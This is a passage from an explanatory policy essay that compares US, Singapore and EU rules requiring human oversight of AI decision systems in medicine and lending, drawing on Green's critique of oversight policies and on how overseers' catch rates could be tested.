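Under American law, human review determines whether a product is regulated as a medical device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the legal definition of a medical device. Makers of excluded software can sell it without clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA explains how it interprets the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 6 January and replaced on 29 January.

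To qualify, software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease. Finally, its maker must intend the professional to be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not "rely primarily" on the software when diagnosing or treating a patient.

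Suppose an agent reads a patient's record, searches the guidelines and recommends a blood thinner. If it shows the physician the diagnosis, the kidney function and the guideline passage it used, she can check each one. She may still have no way to see why the language model gave one fact more weight than another. The agent may also have overlooked a note about a recent stomach bleed, which she would not discover by reviewing only the stated basis.

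The 2026 guidance is more permissive than the 2022 version in one respect. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the FDA previously expected excluded software to offer a list of options. Now it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. This makes sense if only one treatment is appropriate, but the software's maker has to judge that. If it judges wrongly, Kozlovski's objection to showing a single option applies.

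Time pressure still counts against a product. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, explains that the FDA now considers it under the fourth criterion because a physician in an emergency may be unable to review the basis of a recommendation. Covington adds that the FDA has not defined which decisions are time-critical and that the guidance does not address AI. An analysis in the National Law Review notes that the FDA will also consider how automated the software is. An agent that finds the evidence and proposes the treatment might therefore qualify less easily than a simple dose calculator.

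The statute is binding, but the guidance binds neither companies nor the FDA. The fourth criterion depends on what the maker intends the product to allow, not on what physicians do with it. A maker could meet it by displaying good citations, even if most physicians never opened them. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, physicians read the cited passages but still often gave up a correct answer when a passage seemed to support a wrong one.

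### Singapore: expectations for banks and a proposal for agents

On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on managing the risks of AI. The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

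If Jana's bank were in Singapore, it would have to treat her case as needing strong controls. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) reports that credit decisions require more scrutiny than uses such as proofreading emails, because a credit decision can unfairly deny someone a financial service. The bank would also need an inventory of its AI systems that names the people accountable for each one. The bank would remain accountable for the agent even if another company had built it, and its board and senior managers would have to review the risks regularly.

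The MAS guidelines set out "supervisory expectations" (*MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*, The Business Times, 2026), and each institution should work out how best to meet them. MAS guidelines are not law, so a breach isn't an offence in itself, but MAS can consider it when assessing how well a bank manages its risks. The guidelines give Jana no right of her own. The parts on governance and risk assessment take effect on 7 October 2027, and those on controls, including testing and human oversight, take effect a year later.

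MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on further guidance for agents. It has already published a proposal, the July 2026 white paper Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), which it developed with financial and technology companies. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026), the white paper starts from the observation that agents increasingly act too fast for people to intervene. MLex's *Singapore sets AI agent safeguards for banks, financial-services firms* (2026) reports that checkpoints would therefore validate an agent's actions before they take effect. These checkpoints resemble the policy floor in Pacella and colleagues' experiment.

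SAFR is still a proposal, and its pilots have not started. It would probably help more with payments than with Jana's loan. A checkpoint can verify that the agent is allowed to recommend refusals, but it can't verify whether the debt is hers unless someone has also set it up to compare dates of birth.

### Which rules require proof

None of the four rules specifies what share of errors an overseer must catch. Some come closer than others to requiring someone to find out what share the overseer does catch.

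| Rule | Legal force | Evidence that oversight works |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding, from December 2027 for credit | Oversight must be effective, but the articles prescribe no test |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding now | None in advance, though a court can examine how the bank really decides |
| Cures Act exclusion | Binding statute with non-binding guidance | None: the professional must be able to review, but nobody has to measure whether she does |
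| MAS guidelines | Supervisory expectations, from October 2028 for human oversight | Testing and monitoring, in a form that each institution chooses |

The AI Act is the law most likely to require that oversight be measured, because it requires that people can oversee a system effectively, and testing may show that they can't. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to check compliance with Article 14, from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. The agent's provider could use a checklist to confirm that the screen has an override button and that the manual mentions automation bias, while an experiment would measure how many wrong refusals loan officers overturn.

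The choice between these methods will largely determine what Article 14 achieves. Providers of credit systems generally assess their own compliance, and most would presumably choose the checklist unless a standard or an authority required more. In practice, the Act may therefore require little more than the presence of a trained overseer. Article 22 of the GDPR goes further by requiring the person to have a real influence on the decision, but an officer can have that influence and still miss most of the agent's mistakes.

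### Green's objection and Elish's warning

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms. The first of his two objections is that people can't do what the policies ask of them. They are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and giving them explanations or letting them override the algorithm does not reliably help.

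The second objection, which builds on the first, is that officials may approve an algorithm they would otherwise reject as too inaccurate or unfair if they believe a person will catch its errors. Oversight then makes people more willing to use a flawed system without making it safer. By this argument, a rule that does nothing for Jana could be worse than no rule, because without the rule the bank might not have bought the agent.

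The second objection applies especially well to the American exclusion, because the FDA does not check the software first partly on the ground that a physician can. If physicians check poorly, neither they nor the FDA have scrutinized the product effectively. The defence of the exclusion is that many such products are simple, and that requiring clearance for all of them would delay useful tools. That is persuasive for a program that looks up a guideline, but less so for an agent that selects its own evidence.

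Green's first objection is true of many overseers but not all. The physicians who used CORA, for example, usually kept their own correct answer when its advice was wrong. Whether oversight works depends on the task, the evidence shown and what the overseer knows, so a general promise of oversight is worth little. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further than Green and objects, too strongly, that there is no evidence that oversight works.

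In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" to describe what happens to the overseer when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In an automated system, the nearest person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. Much of the public discussion blamed the pilots, although automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude.

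The loan officer is in a similar position if Jana complains. The log shows that the officer approved the refusal, but it may not show that the officer had 90 files that day or that the agent had presented the car loan as Jana's. The AI Act places its duties on the provider and the bank, so they would face any fine, but it doesn't prevent the bank from disciplining the officer. A physician who uses excluded software faces more risk, because a patient can sue her for malpractice and no regulator has examined the product beforehand. A contract can move some of this risk to the company, as Utah's agreement with Doctronic tries to do.

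### Testing oversight and holding institutions responsible

Green proposes making institutions answerable for oversight instead of relying on individual overseers. A government agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review this justification before the agency could go ahead. A bank's customers have no comparable role, so a financial regulator would have to review the bank's justification. MAS's guidelines include part of this arrangement, since they hold the board accountable, but banks don't need advance approval for each agent.

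Testing whether officers catch enough wrong refusals takes a large sample. Suppose the bank gives its officers 100 wrong refusals, mixed with several hundred sound ones, and they overturn 60 of the wrong ones. If the cases are independent, their true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. With the error and spoil rates from the earlier break-even example (5% and 3%), they would need to catch more than 57%, so this test is too small to show whether they do. If they kept overturning 60%, the bank would need about 1,000 wrong refusals to establish that their true rate is above 57%.

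A regulator would also have to decide which errors matter most. The bank may care more about loans that customers don't repay, while Jana cares about the refusal. If the regulator gives wrong refusals twice the weight, the officers need a catch rate of only about 29%, and the same result becomes a clear pass.

Requiring proof could also keep out systems that would improve on current decisions. Loan officers without an agent make mistakes too, and may refuse people for worse reasons than a mixed-up name. The test should therefore compare the agent and its overseers with how the bank decides now. If they do no better, Green's argument against using the system is strong. If they do much better, but only because the agent is accurate, the result supports using the agent but not having an officer approve every file.

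Banks have a financial reason to want this information. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight accounted for 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. Pan argues that a bank should be able to say which risk each human checkpoint reduces. He accepts that some checkpoints may be necessary for audit or accountability even if people rarely intervene. His company sells technology to businesses that build such systems, so he has a reason to favour fewer checkpoints, but a bank that measured its checkpoints might also find that it needs better ones.

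A test before deployment can't show how officers will behave after a year of mostly correct recommendations. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers, and then became worse at detecting even obvious errors. He recommends testing whether users can still detect failures after repeated exposure, and monitoring over-reliance once the system is in use.

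In the EU, such repeated tests would fit naturally under the deployer's duty to monitor the system. But under Article 26 of the AI Act, a bank fulfils that duty by following the internal governance rules of financial services law. The bank's financial supervisor may therefore have more influence than the AI Act on whether anyone tests Jana's loan officer again after the first year.
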